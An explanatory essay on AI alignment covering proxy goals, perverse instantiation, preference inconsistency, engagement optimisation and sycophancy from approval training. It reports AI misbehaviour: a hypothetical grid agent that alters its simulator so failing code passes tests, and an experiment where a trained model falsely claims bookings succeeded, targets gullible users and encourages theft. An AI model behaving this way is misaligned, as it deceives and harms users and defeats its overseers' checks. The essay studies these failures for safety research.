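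The model assumes that everything competes for resources, but Alice may earn more when she is rested and on good terms with her family. An assistant that accounted for this would protect some of her family time, but only as much as helped her earn more.

### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described more extreme cases in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the term "perverse instantiation" for a system that achieves its stated goal by a method its designers did not foresee and would reject. John Danaher explains the examples in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Programmers who want an AI to make people smile probably imagine it telling jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a grin would be more efficient. If the programmers forbid the AI from directly manipulating facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.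 A goal of making people happy could lead the AI to implant electrodes in their pleasure centres.

Danaher's explanation is that innate and learned filters keep such options from occurring to people, and that an AI may lack those filters. Unforeseen methods can also be good. Alice would be delighted if her assistant raised her income by finding a tax credit she had never heard of. The smiling example is perverse because it sacrifices nearly everything else that people value.

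Bostrom accepts that a highly intelligent system might know what its programmers meant. But its goal would be to make people happy, and the programmers' intentions would matter to it only as far as they helped with that.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, made a better objection. Suppose someone tells an AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argued that this instruction has no perverse reading, and that an AI unable to understand the second half would probably not understand "make ten paperclips" either.

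Whether adding the safety clause works depends on how the system gets its goal. If the system acts on the ordinary meaning of a sentence, developers only have to add a few words. If they have to express the goal as a formula or a learned score, counting paperclips is fairly easy, but measuring disturbance to the world is very hard.

### Why prohibitions tend to move the harm

A natural response is to add a rule against each bad method, as Bostrom's programmers do when they forbid their AI to interfere with facial muscles. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a longer example, in which an AI with the goal of human happiness starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the official list. It then plans to invent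 a new drug.

The programmers eventually penalise the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people. The AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. Later, when the programmers can no longer change its goal, it finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

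Each ban leaves the original goal in place. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly, since the AI was attempting it. Similar behaviours are likely to score almost as well, so the AI moves to the closest one that the ban does not cover.

The same thing happens in the hours example if Alice has a third use for her time. Suppose she spends 20 hours earning, 40 with her family and 40 with friends, and her utility is the sum of the three square roots, or 17.1. An assistant that maximises her income would reduce this to 10. If she tells it to leave her at least 40 hours for her family, it moves all her time with friends into earning, and her utility is 14.1, which is better than without the rule but still worse than if she had never asked for more income.

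According to Arbital, the problem depends on three conditions:

- The system selects options by their consequences, or by some other search that can find a substitute for a blocked option.
- The domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the substitutes. In noughts and crosses, a designer could ban the centre square and check that no other square does the same job.
- Nobody can state exactly what counts as success. A chess program needs no list of bad moves, because the rules define checkmate.

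There are real cases of this among people and, to some extent, machines. When a law closes a profitable loophole, businesses often find another just outside its wording. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required part of each fleet to stay out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko assigned warships to that role, which turned out to be useful. This was one of several exploits that led to rule changes.

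A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that anyone would build an advanced AI by maximising a goal and ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties. He thought this approach so hopeless that he expected sensible developers to choose another. His objection makes the drug story less plausible as a forecast, but developers can end up doing something similar if they respond to each failure in testing with a specific correction. Marklund and colleagues imagine a software agent that runs an electricity grid and has to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. They note that designers can fix any failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

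Arbital's alternative is to replace the list of forbidden strategies with a list of strategies that people have approved, and let the system use only those. Like a quantilizer's base distribution, this list excludes good ideas that nobody has had yet.

### Protecting what the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. If those attributes stay fixed and the proxy is correct about the value of the rest, every gain in the proxy is also a gain for the person.

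In Alice's case, this remedy may leave the assistant with nothing to do. If her family time has to stay at 80 hours, her working time has to stay at 20, so the assistant could raise her income only by using those 20 hours better or by finding unused resources.

The remedy also assumes that the system can avoid changing things that nobody has told it about. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by penalising change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an AI according to how far the world differs from one in which the AI never existed. But someone who asks an AI for a better life wants the world to differ from that one. A strong penalty would therefore block much of the benefit, and weakening it would leave room for the harm.

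The other remedy is to keep updating the goal. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny gain. The only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the robot off immediately.

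Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this helps to raise the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility the person gains from it per unit of resource. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, small increases in the proxy also increase the person's utility. At 20 hours of work, an extra hour of earning is worth about twice as much to Alice as an hour with her family, so income is the right goal. At 50 hours the two are worth the same, and she should tell the assistant to stop.

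This works only if the assistant changes her life slowly enough for her to notice the effects in time. Suppose that each month it moves another ten hours of her week from family to work, and the strain at home becomes obvious only three months after she passes the best balance. By then she is working 80 hours a week and has lost everything she gained. The assistant must also not interfere with her ability to change the goal.

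Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result, because the process then converges on the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot keeps everything else fixed. However, the combined method needs the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

Each updating scheme also requires Alice to know how much she currently values every attribute, including those she leaves out. The schemes therefore suit cases where she omits attributes because a full list would be too long to write. They help much less with attributes she has never thought about, since she won't know to check them. Replacing a fixed goal with one that the system treats as uncertain would relax the requirement for this knowledge.

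### Do language models fill in the gaps?

Systems trained on human language have an advantage over the robots in these examples because their training text contains a great deal about what people want. A modern assistant hardly needs to be told that Alice would object to a paralysed face. If it can infer her other wishes equally well, a short instruction may be enough.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that language models can meet requirements left out of their instructions. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left some of these out of the instructions. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models still met the omitted requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The strongest of the three models did so in 44.7 per cent of cases.

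The models were best at guessing requirements about format, which they got right 70.7 per cent of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather, the rate was 22.9 per cent. When developers updated a model, its performance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20 per cent on an unstated requirement as on a stated one.

More recent tests cover agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements that the agent could discover by looking around. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the tasks. Newer models were not consistently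 better. GPT-5 scored 44.9 per cent, but its successor, GPT-5.1, scored only 20.5 per cent.

These scores probably understate what the agents could do in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work for the data company Labelbox, kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and the agents could not ask questions. GPT-5.2-pro also met an average of 72.7 per cent of the requirements in each task, so many of its failures were partial.

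In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of online shopping, agents can ask the shopper questions but still miss many requirements that the request leaves out. GPT-5.4 satisfied 88.1 per cent of the requirements stated in the request, but about 70 per cent of those in the shopper's profile and about 71 per cent of those it had to ask about. Across seven models, average accuracy fell from 51.8 per cent on requests with at most one implicit requirement to 27.2 per cent on those with three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect.

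These results count against the crudest versions of the problem. Bostrom's examples violate wishes that nearly everyone shares, and those are the easiest to learn from text. The remaining omissions are more likely to be personal or to depend on circumstances, such as Alice's weekly dinner with her sister. None of the three tests measured welfare or involved a system searching hard for a higher score, so they do not show how much damage these omissions would do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies even if only one attribute is missing, but it assumes that the system optimises the incomplete goal to the limit.

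Alice could try to write down everything she wants. When Yang and colleagues put up to 19 requirements into a single set of instructions, performance on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19 per cent, partly because models have trouble following long lists and partly because the requirements can conflict.

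## Preferences that contradict one another

Alice's assistant may not be able to rank plans consistently even with a complete list of what she values. People sometimes prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Their preferences also change with how a question is worded, when it is asked and what form the answer takes. A system that counts every preferred change as an improvement can keep recording improvements for such a person while she gets no better off.

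### Four kinds of inconsistency

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles of preference with a set of five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4. When choosing between adjacent gambles, several people ignored the small difference in odds and took the bigger prize. When choosing between the first and the last, they took the better odds. Tversky tested only eight people, whom he chose because a preliminary test suggested they might behave this way, so his experiment shows that cycles occur but not how common they are.

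The same habit could affect where Alice lives. Suppose her assistant keeps finding flats that are each £20 a month cheaper and three minutes further from her friends than the last. She barely notices three minutes, so she approves each move. After 20 moves she saves £400 a month and lives an hour further away, in a flat she would have rejected if the assistant had offered it at the start.

Framing effects occur when two descriptions of the same options lead to different choices. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Other people read that 400 would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose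 it. An assistant that learned which wording Alice responds to could get her to approve either of two plans.

People's choices can also conflict with the prices they set. In a typical experiment, one bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and another offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. The two are worth almost the same on average. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one, an inconsistency that economists call preference reversal. When David Grether and Charles Plott tested this with real money in 1979, expecting it to disappear, people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one about 70 per cent of the time.

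Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In a 1995 experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both came closer. A common model multiplies the value of everything after the present by a factor β less than 1. Suppose β is 0.6, and a takeaway on Thursday would give Alice 6 units of pleasure that evening but reduce her health and comfort by 8 units afterwards. On Sunday, both effects are in the future, so she weighs 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 against 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and plans to cook. On Thursday, the pleasure is immediate, so she weighs 6 against 4.8 and orders the takeaway.

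### The money pump

Suppose Alice prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 for each swap to an option she prefers. She starts with A and pays $1 to swap it for C, then $1 to swap C for B, and then $1 to swap B for A. She now has what she started with and is $3 poorer, although she preferred each option she received to the one she gave up.

An assistant that adds up Alice's preferences might value each swap at 2 and subtract the price of 1, recording a gain of 3 per round of three swaps. After 100 rounds, it would have recorded a gain of 300, while Alice would have lost 300. This can happen whenever the assistant's score rises each time she accepts a suggestion, even if somebody else gets the money.

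Present bias can produce the same loss. Every Sunday, Alice pays a fee of 1 to cancel Thursday's takeaway, and every Thursday she pays 1 to reinstate it. Over a year, the assistant makes 104 changes that she wanted at the time. She has paid 104 in fees and still eats a takeaway every Thursday.

One objection is that a person who foresees the pump will refuse to take part. Suppose Alice knows that the assistant will make three offers and that a refusal ends the series. She can work backwards from the third offer, when she would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave her with A and 3 poorer, while refusing would leave her with C and 1 poorer. She prefers C to A, so she refuses and pays only once. This protects her only if she can foresee the later offers, which is difficult when they arrive months apart and each concerns a different part of her life.

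The assistant could also ask Alice to compare her final position with her starting one. She would obviously prefer A to A with 3 less money, and she would probably reject the distant flat too. The check is useful, but her answer may depend on how the assistant words the question and whether it asks on Sunday or Thursday.

### What happens when real people lose money this way

Experimenters have used preference reversals to build money pumps. One student in this research valued a risky bet at 550 points and a safer one at 400, yet firmly preferred the safer one. A trader could sell the student the risky bet for 550, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400, making 150 points per round. When the interviewer pressed the student to lower the price of the risky bet, the student refused, believing it was not worth less.

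Actual losses are more persuasive. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced people with inconsistent choices and prices to make trades that lost them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review this experiment and its successors. People who lost money each time they repeated a task quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied what they had learned to new pairs of bets. In a later study, people also applied it to imaginary lotteries whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly corrected themselves by lowering their price for the riskier bet. In another study, people learned the same lesson from hypothetical examples of money pumps.

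People do stop when the loss is obvious and comes within minutes of the choice that caused it. Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about ordinary life, where such open exploitation is rare outside confidence tricks. They suggest people protect themselves from these tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent. Those rules would do little to protect Alice from an assistant she had asked for suggestions. Her losses might also be in friendships or health, and take years to appear.

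Ordinary market experience seems less effective at making people's preferences consistent. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited inconsistent traders. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not. An earlier experiment had found that reversals became less concentrated in one direction over repeated auctions. However, participants also moved their asking prices towards the market prices they had just seen, which could explain part of the change without any improvement in their judgement.

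Researchers also disagree about how deep the inconsistency goes. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined the data and concluded that when incentives reward people for revealing their true valuations, stable preferences combined with random mistakes explain the results well. If so, an assistant that estimates Alice's preferences could average over many of her answers and recover a consistent ranking, which would remove much of the problem. This would not help an assistant that selects for acceptance, because such a system benefits from catching her when she makes a mistake in its favour.

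### Groups can go round in circles too

A group can have cyclical preferences even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose that Alice shares a house with Ben and Cara, and their assistant proposes changes to how they run it. They rank four arrangements as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | D | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A | D |
| Cara | C | A | D | B |

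The household starts with A. Ben and Cara outvote Alice to replace it with C. Alice and Ben then vote to replace C with B, and Alice and Cara vote to replace B with D. Each change passed two to one, yet all three people prefer A to D. An assistant that treated a majority vote as proof of improvement would record three improvements, even though the final outcome is worse for everyone.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that majority voting is open to this kind of manipulation in a wide range of cases. In the standard version of his model, options differ in at least two respects, such as how much a town spends on parks and on roads. Each voter has an ideal option and prefers options closer to it. Unless one option can defeat or tie with every other, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, however far it is from what anyone wants. Whoever chooses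 the proposals and their order can therefore get any result, as long as people vote on each proposal without looking ahead.

Dividing money shows how far such a series can go. Suppose the three housemates share £99 a week:

| Proposal | Alice | Ben | Cara | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| First | 0 | 45 | 45 | Ben, Cara |
| Second | 20 | 0 | 50 | Alice, Cara |
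| Third | 25 | 5 | 0 | Alice, Ben |
| Fourth | 0 | 6 | 1 | Ben, Cara |

Four majority votes have reduced the total from £99 to £7. Everyone is much poorer, and none of the votes involved a misunderstanding or a false statement.

This danger has limits. If options vary in only one respect, such as the temperature of the house, and everyone prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal, majority preferences do not form cycles. People who vote repeatedly may also learn to reject proposals that will lead to bad outcomes. And a system that compared the final division with the first would find that all three people objected to the final one.

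Using more information than a majority vote also helps, but it brings a different weakness. Suppose the assistant gives each arrangement 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. A scores 9, C scores 8, B scores 7 and D scores 6, so the assistant would keep A. Without D, if the assistant scored the other three from 3 points down to 1, they would tie with 6 points each. A wins only because the list includes D, which everybody thinks is worse than A. An assistant that writes the list could therefore influence the result by choosing which options to include that have no chance of winning.

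A single person can behave like this household. If Alice compares plans by their effects on her health, money and friendships, and picks whichever plan is better on two of the three, her criteria function like the three voters. She can then approve a series of changes that ends with a plan worse than her first on every criterion.

### A system trained to steer human choices

To run a money pump, an exploiter must know which inconsistencies a person has. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a machine can find weaknesses to exploit from behavioural data. They collected people's choices in a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each choice from the earlier ones. They then trained an adversary by trial and error against this network, which simulated a person. Finally, they let the adversary control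 what new human volunteers saw or earned.

In the first of three tasks, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face appeared when they earned a reward. The adversary's aim was to make them choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The simulated person was based on the choices of 484 people. When the adversary then played against 157 new volunteers, they chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that equal rewards might suggest.

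The adversary did this through timing. It placed rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone tried the other square and got nothing, they tended to switch back on the next turn, and the adversary would then put a reward on the square they had just left. The two squares offered equal rewards overall, but they did not look equal to the person choosing.

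The second task tested self-control. Over 350 trials, volunteers had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it had no information about how the volunteer was doing. Volunteers made an average of 11.7 errors with its ordering, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is statistically significant but small.

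The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a volunteer received 20 units and could hand some of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It made generous repayments at first to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version was designed to equalise the two players' earnings. It also made generous early repayments to encourage investment, but later repaid in proportion to what it received. The gap in earnings was smaller with this version than with the first version or in a comparison group in which the investor acted at random.

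A welfare-seeking assistant could have the same main parts as this adversary: a model of Alice learned from her past responses, control over what she sees next, and a score that depends on how she responds. If the score counts her approvals, "approve the plan" replaces the target square, and training would favour whatever timing and order of suggestions gets the most approvals. The resemblance ends if the score depends on how her life goes, because her approval then raises the score only when the plan is good for her. The equal-earnings version shows that the same method can serve a decent aim, although it still worked by influencing people who did not know what that aim was.

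The experiments also fall far short of showing that steering people harms them. People earned a cent for each smiley face and had no reason to care which square they picked, so the adversary never had to overcome a strong preference. Its success depended on a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the human-trained simulation to choose the target only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for one trained against that simulation. More data about a particular person might therefore make a system much better at steering her. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes auditing reward schedules for hidden steering, using prediction models small enough for researchers to interpret.

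### When engagement stops tracking welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have wanted to stop eating them and hoped somebody would move the bowl. Refilling a salad bowl would carry less risk of giving the guest more of something they wanted to stop eating.

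Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self may go on to the next one without thinking. The probability that this happens, p, is what they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to keep going.

The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. She therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and after that she consumes another p/(1 − p) that she does not want. Her expected session length T and benefit S are

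E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, her reflective self keeps her off the platform altogether and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that she wants five items per visit. The platform then makes its content more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Benefit to the user |
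|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Session length nearly triples while the benefit falls by nine-tenths, and then the user quits. The longest sessions the platform can achieve are 15 items, and at that length her benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if moreishness is the only thing that changes, maximising engagement leaves the user with no benefit. The platform cannot distinguish the first four rows from a real improvement in quality by session length alone, because better quality would also lengthen sessions.

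Moreishness is not always bad for users, since content that tempts the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable to the reflective one. If v in the same example rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the user's benefit is greatest when p is about 0.55. The platform should therefore keep some tempting content, but maximising engagement would still push p past 0.55 until the benefit is zero.

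Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. This case involves no loss of self-control, and it could arise with an assistant that spreads useful advice over ten conversations.

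Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05 and value, v, always stays within 0.1 of 3. If a user's best option is a five-item session worth about 10 to her, the theorem limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 1.2.

A platform can test which situation it is in by asking people how long they wanted to stay. In the row with p at 0.9, the user wanted five items and consumed 14, and that gap indicates how moreish the content is. Minimising the gap would be a poor target in itself, because a platform could close it by driving everyone away. In the model, reminders to take a break help most when content is highly moreish and do little otherwise.

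All of this is theoretical, and the model leaves out changes in the user's tastes over time. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Most people would probably accept that about eating crisps. But the conclusions depend on this assumption, since a theorist who took the impulsive self's preferences as the real ones would count the longest sessions as the greatest success.

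### Preferences and mistakes look the same from outside

No amount of behavioural data can settle which self is the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases:

behaviour = planner(reward function).

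The observer sees only the left-hand side and has to work out both parts of the right-hand side. This is like being told only that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them.

Even an observer who knew exactly what Alice would do in every possible situation could explain it in at least three absurd ways:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she wants.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does at each moment.
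- She is perfectly irrational, always choosing what she wants least, and what she wants least is exactly what she does.

All three predict every action correctly, so further observation cannot rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever course of action a system chooses, some set of preferences that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

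When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that produces a full explanation of Alice can also produce her behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines of code to the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

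A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each of Alice's biases is in each situation, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". A narrower result does not depend on the conjecture. If everything Alice wants in the correct explanation is reversed, and her planner is also reversed so that it pursues the opposite of its input, the two reversals cancel out. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

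Alice's takeaways show a milder version of the problem. She may want to cook but give in to temptation on Thursdays, or she may want the takeaway but make overly virtuous plans on Sundays. Or she may be consistent, and enjoy both planning healthy meals on Sunday and eating unhealthy ones on Thursday. All three explanations fit her record of orders and cancellations, but they imply different ways for the assistant to help her.

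People make judgements like this about one another all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. An assistant would need some of these too. It might assume that a choice Alice makes well in advance shows what she wants more reliably than one she makes on impulse. With this assumption and a model of present bias, it could infer from her choices on Sundays and Thursdays that she wants to cook, and how strongly temptation affects her. Researchers have built systems that estimate particular biases and preferences together in this way. Another approach starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, then uses data to adjust the model of how they plan.

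Evidence about how someone reaches a decision may help where actions alone do not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want to win and think, from her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, from his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her reasoning differs between the two cases, though her action is the same. Observing that reasoning helps only if the observer can tell which internal steps represent the cards and which represent the opponent's manner, which requires further assumptions.

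What Alice says about herself is useful evidence, but it is also behaviour that needs interpreting. "I regret those takeaways" could express her considered view or a wish to sound sensible. Taking it at face value is an assumption, although usually a reasonable one. Language models may learn many such assumptions from human writing, which is full of people explaining, excusing and criticising one another's choices. If so, an assistant built on a language model is unlikely to conclude that Alice wants the opposite of everything she does, but it could still misjudge closer cases, where people who know her well would disagree.

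Better assumptions also create a new incentive, because a system that has concluded that Alice often acts against her own preferences can expect a higher score from making some of her decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. Their formal model does not represent a person's interest in deciding for herself.

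## When people approve of what harms them

One way to leave Alice in control is to have her mark each of the assistant's answers good or bad, and the developers train it on her marks. Nobody then has to decide whether her Sunday or her Thursday preferences are the real ones. But this trains the assistant to get her approval, and she can approve of an answer that does her no good.

Training can turn a small difference in approval into a large change in behaviour. Suppose thousands of users ask the assistant about their health, and it gives two kinds of answer. Frank answers earn a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time and soothing ones 70 per cent. In a simplified form of training, each round makes an answer more common in proportion to its approval, so that

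odds of a soothing answer after n rounds = starting odds × (70/60)ⁿ.

Suppose also that, at the start, one answer in ten is soothing, and that a frank answer leads to a welfare of 7 and a soothing one to a welfare of 3, as with Alice's walking group and her takeaways.

| Rounds | Soothing answers | Approval | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 61% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 34% | 63% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 71% | 67% | 4.2 |
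| 30 | 92% | 69% | 3.3 |

Average welfare halves while approval keeps rising. Developers who watched only the approval column would count every round as an improvement.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can occur even if a reward model predicts people's judgements perfectly, with none of the errors that Gao and colleagues measured, because those judgements are an unreliable guide to welfare.

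### Why a rating can miss the harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why users reward answers that are bad for them. The most familiar is that people like being agreed with. If Alice asks whether she was right to cancel dinner with her sister for the third time, being told "you have to look after yourself" will probably please her more than being asked how her sister took it.

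Users also rate answers before the effects are known. Alice rates the assistant's reassurance the same night, but any effect on her health appears years later. She can rate only what she sees, so if the assistant tells her that it has booked an appointment with a dietitian, she will be pleased whether or not the booking went through. A few users may deliberately reward harmful answers to train the system to give more of them.

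These faults need different remedies. Asking Alice again in a month would expose the missing appointment, but it would help less with the flattery if she still believed what the assistant told her.

Paid raters have many of the same weaknesses as users, but a system usually has no information about the particular rater who will score its answer, so it can exploit only the mistakes that raters make on average. It may have a user's profile, chat history and current conversation, which let it adapt to the weaknesses of the person giving the feedback.

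### Training a model on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what training on user approval would do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model. Another copy played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini did this more realistically. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and those like the thumbs-down examples less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

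The experiment covered four kinds of use, with about 128,000 different openings:

| Use | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking travel or tickets | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
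| Advice on a risky choice | The good mood of users who had taken the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the stock levels so that nobody would notice.

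In that first experiment, Williams and colleagues assumed that every user would reward such answers. This is implausible for therapy, since most people who ask for help with a gambling problem would presumably be appalled by encouragement to steal. The researchers therefore made only some simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, and had the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, the model learned to identify and encourage them, while treating everyone else appropriately.

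An example with invented ratings shows why such a small group matters. Suppose gameable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and careful advice 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 7. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, giving everyone careful advice averages 6.96 and giving everyone encouragement averages 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest careful advice averages 7.04, the highest of the three. A system that could not tell users apart would get higher ratings from encouragement only if more than five in nine users were gameable.

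The small gain from 6.96 to 7.04 could still shape a model, because training used only the best and worst conversations in each round. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, then even at 2 per cent of users they could supply nearly a third of the top sixteenth of conversations.

The researchers had described the gameable users to the model as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to spot. In follow-up tests without these descriptions, the model still learned to target gameable users when the only difference was that they liked red and the others liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the rest.

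Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead began nudging users away from booking. Arbital's story of the AI and the banned drugs has the same pattern, in which blocking one harmful behaviour leads to another.

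The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the difference in therapy-style talk disappeared. Models that had received extra safety examples sometimes scored better than the original, although they were still harmful in conversations with the users they had learned to target. A test that uses typical prompts may not include any such users.

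Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always defended the harmful answer as good for the user, and often accepted deceiving people for their supposed benefit. This fits the idea that a system can exploit people without any hostile aim. However, it is weak evidence about what drove the behaviour, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Training had rewarded the answers, and the model may have been rationalising them.

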